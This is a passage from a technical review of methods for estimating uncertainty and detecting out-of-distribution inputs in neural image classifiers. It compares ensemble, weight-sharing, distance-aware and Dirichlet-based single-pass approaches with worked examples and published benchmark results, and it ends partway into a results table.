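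Their alternative, an Asymmetric Duo, adds a much smaller network with separate pretraining. It combines the logits of the two networks with learned weights:

f_Duo(x) = T_large · f_large(x) + T_small · f_small(x)

Both weights come from minimising negative log-likelihood on validation images, which takes seconds once the logits are saved. Suppose the large network's logits for two classes are (2, 0), so its top probability is 0.88, and the weights are 0.9 for the large network and 0.3 for the small one. If the small network disagrees, with logits (0, 1), the combined logits are (1.8, 0.3) and the top probability falls to 0.82. If it agrees, with logits (1, 0), the top probability rises slightly to 0.89. The small network can change the system's uncertainty without changing the predicted class.

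A Duo could pair ConvNeXt-Base (15 billion FLOPs, 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet) with a small RegNet (1.6 billion FLOPs, 79.7% accuracy). Adding the RegNet increases computation by 11%, whereas adding a second ConvNeXt would double it. A Duo can therefore use an amount of computation between one pass of the larger network and two, which an ordinary ensemble can't.

Zhou and colleagues tested Duos built around four large networks on ImageNet, the object photographs of Caltech 256, the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, and shifted versions of ImageNet and iWildCam. They report that using 10–20% more FLOPs improved accuracy, uncertainty and selective classification by up to 10–15%. Their summary figure shows improvement as a share of the gap to a perfect score, so raising a score from 0.85 to 0.865 would count as 10%. The learned weights were needed because averaging the logits equally made the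 most unequal pairs less accurate than the large network alone. On Caltech 256, the large network's weight was up to seven times that of the small one.

Most of the improvement in uncertainty remained when Zhou and colleagues kept the large network's predictions and used the Duo only for the uncertainty score, so that part did not depend on better accuracy. But the AUROC in these tests measures how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong predictions, and even the shifted images belong to known classes. The experiments therefore don't test whether a small second network also helps to detect new classes.

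### When disagreement disappears

Larger networks may also disagree less even when they train separately. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse, and first demonstrates it with ensembles of ensembles. Suppose one divides many networks into groups, averages the predictions within each group, and measures the mutual information between groups. The total disagreement splits into two parts:

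total mutual information = mutual information between groups + average mutual information within groups

As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the same prediction, so the first part falls to zero. For the earlier input, on which half of the plausible networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and half predict (0.1, 0.9), the mutual information between very many random groups is the full 0.368 nats for groups of one, 0.184 for groups of two and 0.087 for groups of four. The networks disagree equally in all three cases, but averaging within larger groups hides more of that disagreement.

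Kirsch trained 24 ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups of different sizes. As group size increased, mutual information on SVHN collapsed, and the AUROC for separating SVHN from CIFAR-10 slowly fell. If the groups did not overlap, larger groups also meant fewer to compare, which may explain part of the fall.

Kirsch hypothesises that one wide network works like such a group, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In tests on MNIST, wider networks did have lower mutual information at stable accuracy. Kirsch also recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into smaller sub-models, though he notes that the results could have other explanations. Lobacheva and colleagues had seen a related pattern in 2020, when their largest Wide ResNets gained less from ensembling, but they suspected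 too little regularisation.

Lower mutual information does not necessarily mean worse detection. In the MNIST experiment, the AUROC against Fashion-MNIST rose slightly with width even though the average gap between ID and OOD scores narrowed. But if an engineer replaces the members with wider networks and keeps the old mutual-information threshold, the system could accept many OOD inputs that it used to reject.

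## Can ensemble members share their weights and computation?

A deep ensemble stores and runs a complete network for every member. Several methods use less memory or computation by having members share parts of one network. Sharing weights saves memory, but it saves computation only if members can also reuse each other's intermediate results. The more they reuse, the less their predictions can differ.

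### One matrix for every member

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give all members the same weight matrix W in each layer and let each member rescale its entries. Member i has two vectors, rᵢ with one number per input and sᵢ with one number per output. Its weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ has rank 1, so its rows are all multiples of a single row. Training adjusts W and the vectors together.

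A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 weights, so four independent members need 4,194,304. BatchEnsemble stores one shared matrix and a pair of vectors for each member. Each pair has 2,048 numbers, so the total for four members is 1,056,768, or 0.8% more than one member's layer. The overhead is larger for narrower layers, and Wen and colleagues report 10% for a four-member ResNet-32.

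The computation does not shrink in the same way. The system can apply a member's weights without building Wᵢ:

Wᵢᵀx = (Wᵀ(x ∘ rᵢ)) ∘ sᵢ

Member i scales the input x by rᵢ, multiplies it by the shared matrix and scales the result by sᵢ. The scaled input x ∘ rᵢ differs between members, so each needs its own matrix product. In the example layer, four members need 4,194,304 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), the same as four independent networks, plus 8,192 multiplications for the scaling.

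Wen and colleagues nevertheless report that four members ran three times faster than an ordinary ensemble. BatchEnsemble copies each input four times and runs the copies as one batch, which takes little extra time if the GPU has spare capacity. The saving can also be small. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026), training all four members of a ResNet-18 on every image took 61 minutes with BatchEnsemble, compared with 75 for a deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

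### Several members in one pass

MIMO (multi-input multi-output) avoids the repeated computation. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) change only the first and last layers of a network. The first layer takes M images at once, and each of M output heads classifies one of them. During training, the M images are unrelated, so features of one do not help classify another, and the network divides into M subnetworks. At test time, the system feeds in M copies of the same image and averages the predictions.

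For a Wide ResNet-28-10, this raised the FLOPs from 10.559 to 10.561 billion. But the subnetworks compete for the same hidden units. Havasi and colleagues found that almost every unit responded to only one of the input images, and that subnetworks became less accurate as their number, M, grew. They estimate that a typical network can fit three or four subnetworks.

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) describes a method that divides a network into ensemble members in advance. It uses grouped convolutions, which split a layer's channels into groups and connect each output channel only to inputs in its own group. One wide layer can then hold M separate narrow layers, one for each member, so the members share a forward pass but no weights.

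If a packed network is α times as wide as the original and has one group for each of its M members, a typical layer needs α²/M times as many weights and MACs as the original layer. A four-member packed network therefore needs about as many weights and MACs as one ordinary network at double width, and as many as a four-member deep ensemble at four times the width. Running time can differ considerably from what you would expect from these counts, as the ResNet-50 measurements above show.

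### Masks, extra heads and epinets

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) replaces dropout's random choices with a small, fixed set of masks, each of which switches off certain units to define one member. A setting controls how much the masks overlap, from identical masks, which give identical members, to masks with no overlap, which give separate, smaller networks. Members share weights where their masks overlap, but each still needs its own forward pass. On ImageNet, accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.72 depending on the overlap, compared with 0.71 for one network, 0.69 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.74 for an ensemble of independently trained networks.

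A last-layer ensemble runs the backbone once and attaches several output layers, called heads, to its final features. For ResNet-50, 31 extra heads would increase computation by about 63 million MACs, or 1.6%. But fitting a linear head to fixed features is a convex problem, so heads that start from different random weights approach the same solution, and their predictions stop differing.

An epinet, which *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) introduced, is a small network added to a larger one. It takes features φ(x) from the base network and a random vector z, and its output is added to the base network's output μ(x):

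f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

Each new z gives another prediction. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) defines σ as the sum of a trainable part and a prior network that makes predictions vary with z before any training. Training can cancel this variation where there is data and leave it elsewhere.

The base network runs once, and only the epinet runs again for each z. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) describes an epinet with 768 input features and two hidden layers of 256 units. With 100 classes and ten numbers in z, it would need about 0.5 million MACs per sample. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) averages 1,000 samples per prediction, which for an epinet of this size would take about an eighth of the MACs of one ResNet-50 pass. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024), about a recommendation system at Meta, notes that the saving in computation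 depends on using a small epinet and running its samples as a batch.

The table gives approximate costs for four members, relative to one ordinary network.

| Method | What members share | What repeats for each member | Weights | MACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | nothing | whole network | 4 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble | weight matrices | every matrix product | 1 | 4 |
| Masksembles | weights where masks overlap | forward pass | 1 | up to 4 |
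| MIMO | forward pass and hidden layers | parts of the first and last layers | 1 | 1 |
| Packed Ensemble, double width | forward pass | narrow network inside the wide one | 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer ensemble | backbone | output layer | just over 1 | just over 1 |
| Epinet, four samples | base network | small added network | just over 1 | just over 1 |

### Does BatchEnsemble match a deep ensemble?

In *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, Thuy and Benoit found that BatchEnsemble performed about as well as a deep ensemble. They trained classifiers on synthetic images of five industrial parts and used ten other parts as OOD data. With eight members, BatchEnsemble classified 98.65% of the in-distribution test images correctly, compared with 98.53% for the deep ensemble and 97.72% for a single network. Its members also disagreed at about the same rates as the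 deep ensemble's, rarely on known parts and more often on new ones.

Thuy and Benoit put the deep ensemble's evaluation time at eight times that of one network, because it needs eight separate passes. BatchEnsemble ran its members together and took about 1.5 times as long as one network. The two methods therefore differ in how their members were run as well as in the kind of ensemble. The backbone was a LeNet-5 with 80,865 parameters and 32 × 32 greyscale inputs, which probably left most of the GPU idle, so eight independent copies run in parallel might also have taken much less than eight times as long as one.

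They did not report AUROC. One of their tests accepts images whose predictive entropy is below a threshold and measures accuracy on those images, counting every OOD image as an error. BatchEnsemble beat the deep ensemble at every threshold. But the same threshold can accept different numbers of images for different methods, so a method with higher entropy overall may do well simply by accepting fewer images.

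Zamyatin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested detection on SVHN, using the top class probability as the score. The ensembles had four members, and dropout used four forward passes. The table gives 95% confidence intervals over five seeds.

| Method | AUROC | FPR@95 | Mutual information on CIFAR-10 | Mutual information on SVHN |
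|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.893 ± 0.024 | 0.318 ± 0.071 | | |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 0.297 ± 0.061 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.884 ± 0.009 | 0.324 ± 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.924 ± 0.011 | 0.199 ± 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's AUROC was indistinguishable from a single network's, and its interval did not overlap with the deep ensemble's. Its members barely disagreed, even on SVHN. In a smaller MNIST experiment, the cosine similarity between members' weights was close to 1, and members almost always chose the same class, including on Fashion-MNIST.

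Zamyatin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little diversity. If two BatchEnsemble members have weights A and B, the shared W cancels when A is divided by B entry by entry, so the result must have rank 1. Two independent networks almost never satisfy this. For example, if B contains only ones and A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the quotient equals A, which has rank 2, so no BatchEnsemble could contain both members. In the 1,024 by 1,024 layer, a four-member BatchEnsemble can vary at most 1,056,768 numbers, while four independent matrices have 4,194,304. The sets of four matrices that BatchEnsemble can produce therefore have measure zero among all possible sets, just as a line has zero area within a plane.

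This argument shows that BatchEnsemble cannot reproduce most deep ensembles, but it does not show that BatchEnsemble's members must be alike, because flipping the signs of half the inputs to a layer is also a rank-1 change and can alter the output completely.

Random signs may help explain the conflict. Thuy and Benoit initialized the vectors rᵢ and sᵢ with random signs, which Wen and colleagues had found to increase diversity. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Before training, two members' weights in a large layer have a cosine similarity of about 0 with random signs and 0.64 with the Gaussian. Neither study tested the initial values separately, so their effect on these results is uncertain.

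Zamyatin and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the original BatchEnsemble paper largely to scale. Wen and colleagues used wider, deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs. Larger networks may let members differ more, although Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the original gain came from the extra capacity. Havasi and colleagues found some diversity in a BatchEnsemble built on Wide ResNet-28-10, but its members' predictions were still clearly correlated. Network size cannot explain the industrial result, however, because LeNet-5 is far smaller than ResNet-18.

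Zamyatin and colleagues also tried giving members more freedom by rescaling individual weights within each convolution filter instead of whole channels. AUROC rose to 0.911 ± 0.013, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.938 to 0.931. For a 3 × 3 filter, each member needs six numbers of its own in addition to the nine shared weights. Four members would store 33 numbers per filter, compared with 36 for a deep ensemble, so this version loses nearly all of the memory saving.

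### Other tests of shared members

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these methods on driving scenes, where the network labels every pixel. Each ensemble had four members, and dropout used ten passes. Segmentation quality is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Method | OOD AUROC | Segmentation quality |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.813 | 71.6% |
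| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.832 | 68.8% |
| MIMO | 0.801 | 71.0% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.834 | 64.9% |
| Masksembles | 0.833 | 67.6% |
| Packed Ensemble | 0.826 | 71.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.840 | 74.9% |

BatchEnsemble came close to the deep ensemble's AUROC here, but it was the worst at segmentation. A plot of AUROC against inference cost would not show this. The Packed Ensemble improved detection less, but it matched the segmentation quality of a single network and used a quarter of the deep ensemble's parameters.

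Lafage and colleagues tested a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet. A deep ensemble of three models raised far-OOD AUROC from 0.908 to 0.921, while the Packed Ensemble scored 0.898 and MIMO 0.891. Packed Ensembles and MIMO both run their members inside one network, so each member may have had too little capacity for a task with 1,000 classes.

### Forcing the heads apart

Last-layer ensembles don't divide the backbone that way, but their heads need another source of disagreement. One approach penalises heads whose weight vectors point in similar directions, although heads with different weights can still give the same outputs. If two features are always equal on the training data, a head that uses only the first and a head that uses only the second have perpendicular weights but make identical predictions on that data.

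Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, penalise similar responses instead. Each head first turns the backbone's features into a short vector of D numbers, then classifies that vector. For N training images and K heads, the matrix Z contains all these vectors, shifted to have mean zero, and the penalty is

(1/KD) ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²

It is zero when every number has variance 1 and no two are correlated across the training images, so the heads have to respond to different patterns in the features. The backbone still runs only once at test time.

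They tested 32 heads on a frozen ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The ensembles in the table use mutual information as the score.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heads | 0.812 | 0.858 |
| Heads with perpendicular weights | 0.843 | 0.892 |
| Heads with the covariance penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| Top class probability, one network | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 0.887 | 0.934 |

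The penalty made disagreement a much better score, but only about as good as the top class probability, which the original network provides without extra heads. KNN was better than both, though it has to store and search the training features. On a stronger backbone, Wide ResNet-28-10, far-OOD AUROC was 0.946 with the covariance penalty, compared with 0.922 with perpendicular weights.

### Perturb and correct

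*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) makes ensemble members from one trained network. The method randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer to keep its outputs on in-distribution calibration images close to the originals. The adjustment is a least-squares fit and needs no labels. Members should agree on familiar inputs but can differ where the correction no longer works.

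Suppose a hidden unit outputs x₁, the next layer passes that value on, and every calibration input has x₁ = x₂. One random change makes the hidden unit output x₁ + 0.5x₂. The correction multiplies this by 2/3, which restores the original output on all calibration inputs. Another change makes the unit output x₁ − 0.5x₂, which the correction multiplies by 2. For the familiar input (1, 1), both resulting ensemble members output 1, like the original network. For (1, −1), they output 0.33 and 3.

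On CIFAR-10, a 50-member version of Perturb and Correct reached an AUROC of 0.916 on near-OOD images and 0.951 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.911 and 0.946 for a deep ensemble of five and 0.881 and 0.922 for an epinet. But the 50 members took 7.53 ms per image, about the same as 50 independently trained networks (7.26 ms). If time grows in proportion to the number of members, the five-member ensemble would take about 0.73 ms, so Perturb and Correct would take roughly ten times as long for a gain of 0.005 in AUROC.

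The method's clear savings are in training time and storage. The base network took 8,010 seconds to train. Building the members then took at most about 100 seconds, and the system can reconstruct them from one 42.7 MiB network. Fifty separate networks would need 50 training runs and about 2,133 MiB.

Inference also takes little extra computation if the members differ only near the end of the network. Quint perturbed just the last block of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, so all 20 members could share the earlier computation. The ensemble processed 98.4 images per second, compared with 100.4 for the original network. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.765 and far-OOD AUROC from 0.860 to 0.879, while accuracy fell from 81.07% to 80.83%. Quint chose the perturbation size using ID data, but settled on the rule for choosing it after seeing OOD results at several sizes.

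### Which differences help detection

Ensemble members need to produce different outputs, but more disagreement is useful only if it separates OOD inputs from ID ones. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the covariance penalty of Gillis, Xu and colleagues increased the variance of the heads' predictions on ID images about 170-fold compared with perpendicular weights, but far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.679 to 0.605. On ResNet-18, making the penalty eight times stronger than its best setting made the heads more diverse but reduced AUROC on both near- and far-OOD images.

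The ImageNet test of Perturb and Correct shows that agreement on familiar inputs improves out-of-distribution detection. Random changes without the correction gave AUROCs of 0.725 and 0.844, worse than the original network. Adding the correction raised them by 0.040 and 0.035.

Members also have to differ in the features that distinguish OOD images. A single-pass score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, reached 0.788 and 0.926 on the same network. Quint found that the features that vary least among ID images were the most useful for this score, with the 96 lowest-variance directions alone giving a near-OOD AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.683 for the 96 highest. Perturb and Correct acted more on the high-variance directions than on the low-variance ones, with 27% of its effect in the top 96 and 5% in the bottom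 96. Its members could therefore agree on an image that the distance score flagged as unfamiliar.

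## Can one forward pass replace many?

On ImageNet, a Mahalanobis distance score needed only one forward pass to detect OOD images better than Quint's 20-member ensemble did. Several uncertainty methods build on the same idea, that an input is probably OOD if the features a trained network extracts from it lie far from those of the training data. Measuring that distance doesn't require a second set of weights, so the backbone runs only once.

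### When features collapse

The distance is informative only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs unusual features, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a mouse. The middle layers represent the mouse and a cat differently, but the difference has almost disappeared by the last hidden layer, and the network confidently labels the mouse as a cat. Researchers call this feature collapse. No score computed from the last layer's features can fix it, because inputs with identical features get identical scores.

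Preventing collapse means limiting how much the network can shrink distances. If h(x) is the feature vector for input x, the usual requirement is

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖, with L₁ > 0

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

Spectral normalisation is the most common way to impose this. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, the software estimates this factor by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, then scales the matrix down if the factor exceeds a limit c. This adds no computation at inference, because the network uses the scaled weights as it would any others.

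On its own, the limit provides only the upper bound. A matrix of zeros satisfies any limit, yet it sends every input to the same point. The lower bound needs residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most c, and c is below 1, g cannot cancel the difference between two inputs:

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

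With c = 0.5, two inputs at distance 1 stay at least 0.5 apart after one block. This guaranteed distance falls to 0.001 after ten blocks, compared with 0.35 if c = 0.1.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows the effect on the "two moons" dataset, two interlocking crescents of points. A Gaussian process attached to a plain feed-forward network gave confident predictions even far from the data. With residual connections and spectral normalisation, the uncertainty was close to ideal. According to the paper, batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, can stretch distances again unless training limits it too.

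These bounds also apply to distances between pixel values, which may not match differences in content. Moving a photograph a few pixels sideways can change more pixel values than replacing a small object in it. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) note that a suitable distance is hard to choose for such data. They also found that the strength of some regularisation techniques correlated only weakly with OOD detection performance.

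Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid retraining by taking features from an earlier layer. For each layer, they divide the variance within classes by the total variance of the features. They treat a layer as collapsed if this ratio is below 0.2, which means that each class has shrunk to a tight cluster. Among the remaining layers, they choose the one whose features best classify validation images by the nearest class average. They then compress these features and fit a distance-aware model to them. With this method, VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, performed as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation. However, the ratio is computed only from ID data, so a layer can pass the test and still map some OOD images onto a known class.

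### A new last layer or a density

Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). SNGP applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

An ordinary last layer is linear, so its logits keep growing as the features move away from the decision boundary. In a two-class problem, doubling a logit from 3 to 6 raises the top probability from 0.95 to 0.998, even if no training example is nearby. A Gaussian process instead uses a kernel, such as k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2ℓ²), that falls towards zero with distance. Training examples therefore have little effect on the prediction for a distant input, and its variance returns to the high value it had before training.

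An exact Gaussian process would compare each input with every training example. SNGP works around this as follows:

1. It passes the features h through D fixed random cosine functions, giving a vector φ(h). The product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) approximates the kernel.
2. During training, it learns output weights β and accumulates a matrix describing which directions of φ the data covered. The inverse of this matrix is the covariance Σ.
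3. At test time, it runs the backbone once and computes the logits φᵀβ and the variance φᵀΣφ.
4. It shrinks the logits where the variance is high and converts them to probabilities.

With D = 1,024, computing the variance takes about a million multiplications, compared with 4.09 billion for a pass through ResNet-50. SNGP's output layer is a form of last-layer Laplace with random cosine features. The main difference is that SNGP also trains the backbone to preserve distances, so an engineer cannot add the full method to a finished network.

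DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), also trains the backbone with spectral normalisation but keeps the usual last layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features z of each class y and adds these up, weighted by how common each class is:

q(z) = Σ_y q(y) q(z | y)

A low density q(z) indicates an OOD input. For inputs with high density, the entropy of the ordinary class probabilities measures ambiguity between classes.

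Suppose a classifier uses one feature, z, to separate two equally common classes with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 0.5. A typical input at z = 1 has density 0.40. At z = 0, halfway between the classes, the density is 0.11 and the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5. At z = 4, it gives the second class a probability of almost 1, but the density is about 0.000000006. Entropy would flag only the ambiguous input at z = 0, so density is needed to detect the unfamiliar input at z = 4.

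For ten classes and 512 features, the density adds little computation. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, as for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a separate covariance matrix for each class would take 16.8 GB. Evaluating all of them would need about 4.2 billion multiplications, roughly doubling the computation of the forward pass. ImageNet also has at most 1,300 training images per class, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 2,048 features. Sharing one matrix among all classes avoids these problems but assumes that every class has the same covariance.

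### GAPA leaves the weights alone

GAPA (Gaussian Process Activations) takes a trained network and treats a layer's nonlinearity φ, such as ReLU or tanh, as an unknown function observed only at certain points. To get these points, it runs the training inputs through the network and stores the layer's pre-activations, which are the values that enter φ. Clustering them with k-means can reduce them to a smaller set of centres.

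The Gaussian process starts from a prior mean and corrects it using the observed values. For a new pre-activation vector z\*, stored vectors Z and observed values Y, the posterior mean is

μ(z\*) = φ(z\*) + k(z\*, Z)(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹(Y − φ(Z))

K holds the kernel values between stored points, and σₙ² is a small constant for numerical stability. The last bracket is the residual, the difference between the observed values and the prior mean. GAPA uses φ as the prior mean and computes the observed values Y by applying φ to the stored points Z, so the residual is zero and the posterior mean is φ(z\*) for every input.

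The variance does change. GAPA finds the K nearest stored points and computes, for neuron i,

σᵢ²(z\*) = kᵢ(z\*, z\*) − kᵢᵀ(Kᵢ + σₙ²I)⁻¹kᵢ

The vector kᵢ contains the kernel values between z\* and its neighbours, and the matrix Kᵢ contains those among the neighbours. As in VaLLA, the second term is the reduction from the stored points. Bergna and colleagues use the kernel cᵢ² exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²). They set cᵢ to the standard deviation of the neuron's pre-activations and ℓ to the median distance between training points, so fitting needs no labels or gradients.

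The variance formula does not include the observed values Y. ReLU's output is known for any input, so the variance is easier to understand as a measure of distance from the stored activations than as uncertainty about the function. The variance also cannot exceed cᵢ², so GAPA gives nearly the same variance to a distant input and one ten times further away.

Using only K neighbours keeps the algebra small. Conditioning on all of 55,000 stored points would involve a matrix with three billion entries, whereas 50 neighbours need only 2,500. Bergna and colleagues prove that this shortcut never lowers the variance. Let A be the nearest points and B the other stored points. Adding B to A reduces the variance by

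k(\*, B | A)(K(B, B | A) + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(B, \* | A)

where "| A" marks the covariance that remains after conditioning on A. The matrix in the middle is positive definite, so the reduction cannot be negative.

The proof assumes a fixed kernel and compares the neighbours with the full stored set. It does not cover the k-means step, because the cluster centres need not be real activations. If k-means merged activations at −1 and 1 into a centre at 0, the variance would be almost zero at 0, where there is no training data. Higher variance also does not always improve detection, since it can rise for ID inputs too.

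### Two neurons

Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, c and ℓ are both 1, and σₙ² is negligible. The stored pre-activations are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A familiar input gives (1, 0.5) and an unfamiliar one gives (3, 1). The next layer computes a single logit with weights 2 and −1.

Two rules carry the variance forward. For a linear layer with weights W, and for a nonlinearity g at mean μ, they are

v_out = (W ∘ W) v_in and v_out ≈ g′(μ)² v_in

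The linear rule squares each weight, so if each neuron has variance v, the logit's variance is 4v + 1v = 5v. The last row of the table uses the probit approximation.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | (1, 0.5) | (3, 1) |
| Variance per neuron, nearest point only | 0.221 | 0.982 |
| Variance per neuron, both points | 0.178 | 0.982 |
| Logit | 1.5 | 5 |
| Variance of the logit | 0.89 | 4.91 |
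| Top probability, plain network | 0.82 | 0.993 |
| Top probability, with GAPA | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Dropping the second stored point raises the familiar input's variance from 0.178 to 0.221, as the proof allows. The logit variance correctly ranks the unfamiliar input as more uncertain, but predictive entropy still ranks it as less uncertain because its logit is so large that the top probability is still 0.95 after the correction. SNGP can fail in the same way. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, presents combining logit size and variance as an advantage, since distance from the decision boundary and distance from the data both matter. A score that isolates the variance may be safer for detecting OOD inputs. In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests above, GAPA detected OOD images better with mutual information than with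 predictive entropy.

GAPA's diagonal covariance ignores correlations between neurons, so it gives the logit in the example a variance of 5v. The variance would be v if the two neurons' errors were always equal, because they would partly cancel, and 9v if the errors were always equal in size but opposite in sign. A full covariance for a layer of 2,048 neurons would need 4.2 million entries per input, and every later layer would have to transform it.

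The rule for nonlinearities can also remove the signal. At an input of 2, tanh is so flat that it passes on only 0.5% of the variance, and a ReLU with a negative input passes on none. This may help explain why GAPA gave a higher AUROC near the output. On MNIST, the AUROC by predictive entropy was 0.915 with GAPA at the first layer and 0.951 at the fourth, and on Fashion-MNIST it rose from 0.870 to 0.973. But the fourth layer gave worse class probabilities, with a negative log-likelihood on MNIST of 0.117, compared with 0.068 at the third. An engineer can also use GAPA at several layers, and each then adds its own variance to the variance from the layer before.

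Bergna and colleagues say that GAPA preserves the network's predictions exactly. This is true of the logits, because their rule passes the mean through each layer unchanged. It may not be true of the final probabilities, because GAPA shrinks each logit according to its own variance. If one class has a logit of 3 with variance 10 and another has a logit of 2 with no variance, the first shrinks to 1.35, below the second. The system should therefore choose the class from the original logits.

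At test time, GAPA needs the stored points, a search index and the kernel settings. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, 50,000 stored points take 410 MB, as much as the four extra networks in a five-member ResNet-50 ensemble.

### Learning the spread directly

A network can also learn to output the spread of predictions that an ensemble would produce. Ordinary distillation trains a student network to copy the ensemble's average, which discards information about how much the members disagree. Two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give the student the same target as two members that both predict (0.5, 0.5).

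Malinin and colleagues developed distribution distillation in 2019 to keep this information. The student outputs the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The mean probability of class k is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of the parameters. A large S concentrates the distribution around its mean, and a small S spreads it out. Training runs each input through every ensemble member, then adjusts the student to make their predictions likely under its Dirichlet. For the disagreeing pair, the best fit has both parameters at about 0.65, which favours extreme probabilities over balanced ones. For the agreeing pair, the fit keeps improving as the parameters grow, so the student learns a large S.

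The student needs one pass per input, but the whole ensemble still has to be trained first. The student also learns about disagreement only from the inputs used for distillation. If these are the training data, the members mostly agree on them, and distillation does not force S to fall on a new kind of input. Neither Bergna and colleagues' comparison nor the one below includes a distilled ensemble, so neither shows where one would lie on a Pareto frontier.

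Evidential networks also output a Dirichlet but learn it from the labels, without an ensemble. They treat S, the sum of the Dirichlet's parameters, as the amount of evidence. Parameters of (50, 50) and (0.5, 0.5) both give each class a mean probability of 0.5, but the variance of that probability is 0.0025 and 0.125 respectively. Each training example has only one label, which helps to fix the mean but provides little information about S, so the choice of loss function largely determines how much evidence the network outputs. Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to this choice as a known problem, along with overconfidence on far-OOD inputs.

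Researchers have tried two main remedies for that overconfidence. Prior networks train on additional OOD data, so they depend on how closely that data resembles the OOD inputs they meet in use. Posterior networks estimate feature density and reduce the evidence where it is low. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) introduces DAEDL, which combines an evidential network with a DDU-style density. *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) lists DAEDL's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN as 0.892 ± 0.010, compared with 0.811 ± 0.045 for the basic evidential network. DAEDL also changes how the network produces its parameters, so the density may not account for the whole gain.

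### MoDEX against five networks

Yoon and Kim's method, MoDEX (Mixture of Dirichlet Experts), outputs one Dirichlet distribution for each class. All of them share the parameters α, but the k-th adds τₖ to the parameter for class k. The network also outputs the mixture weights ω. The uncertainty score is the total variance of the class probabilities, which is the sum of the variance between the Dirichlets and the variance within them.

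With two classes, α = (1, 1) and τ = (8, 8), the two Dirichlets have parameters (9, 1) and (1, 9) and mean predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If they have equal weights, the disagreement between them contributes 0.32 to the score and the spread within them contributes 0.016. If all the weight goes to the first Dirichlet, the score falls to 0.016. One pass can therefore represent the same pattern as two confident networks that disagree, provided the network has learned to output equal weights for unfamiliar inputs.

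Yoon and Kim compared MoDEX with a deep ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, with in-distribution (ID) images as the positive class. Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID, and recall is the share of ID images accepted. They timed the methods with VGG-16 on an RTX 4060 GPU, using ten passes for dropout. The results for dropout and the basic evidential network come from earlier papers.

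| Method | Accuracy | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Time per 64 images (ms) |
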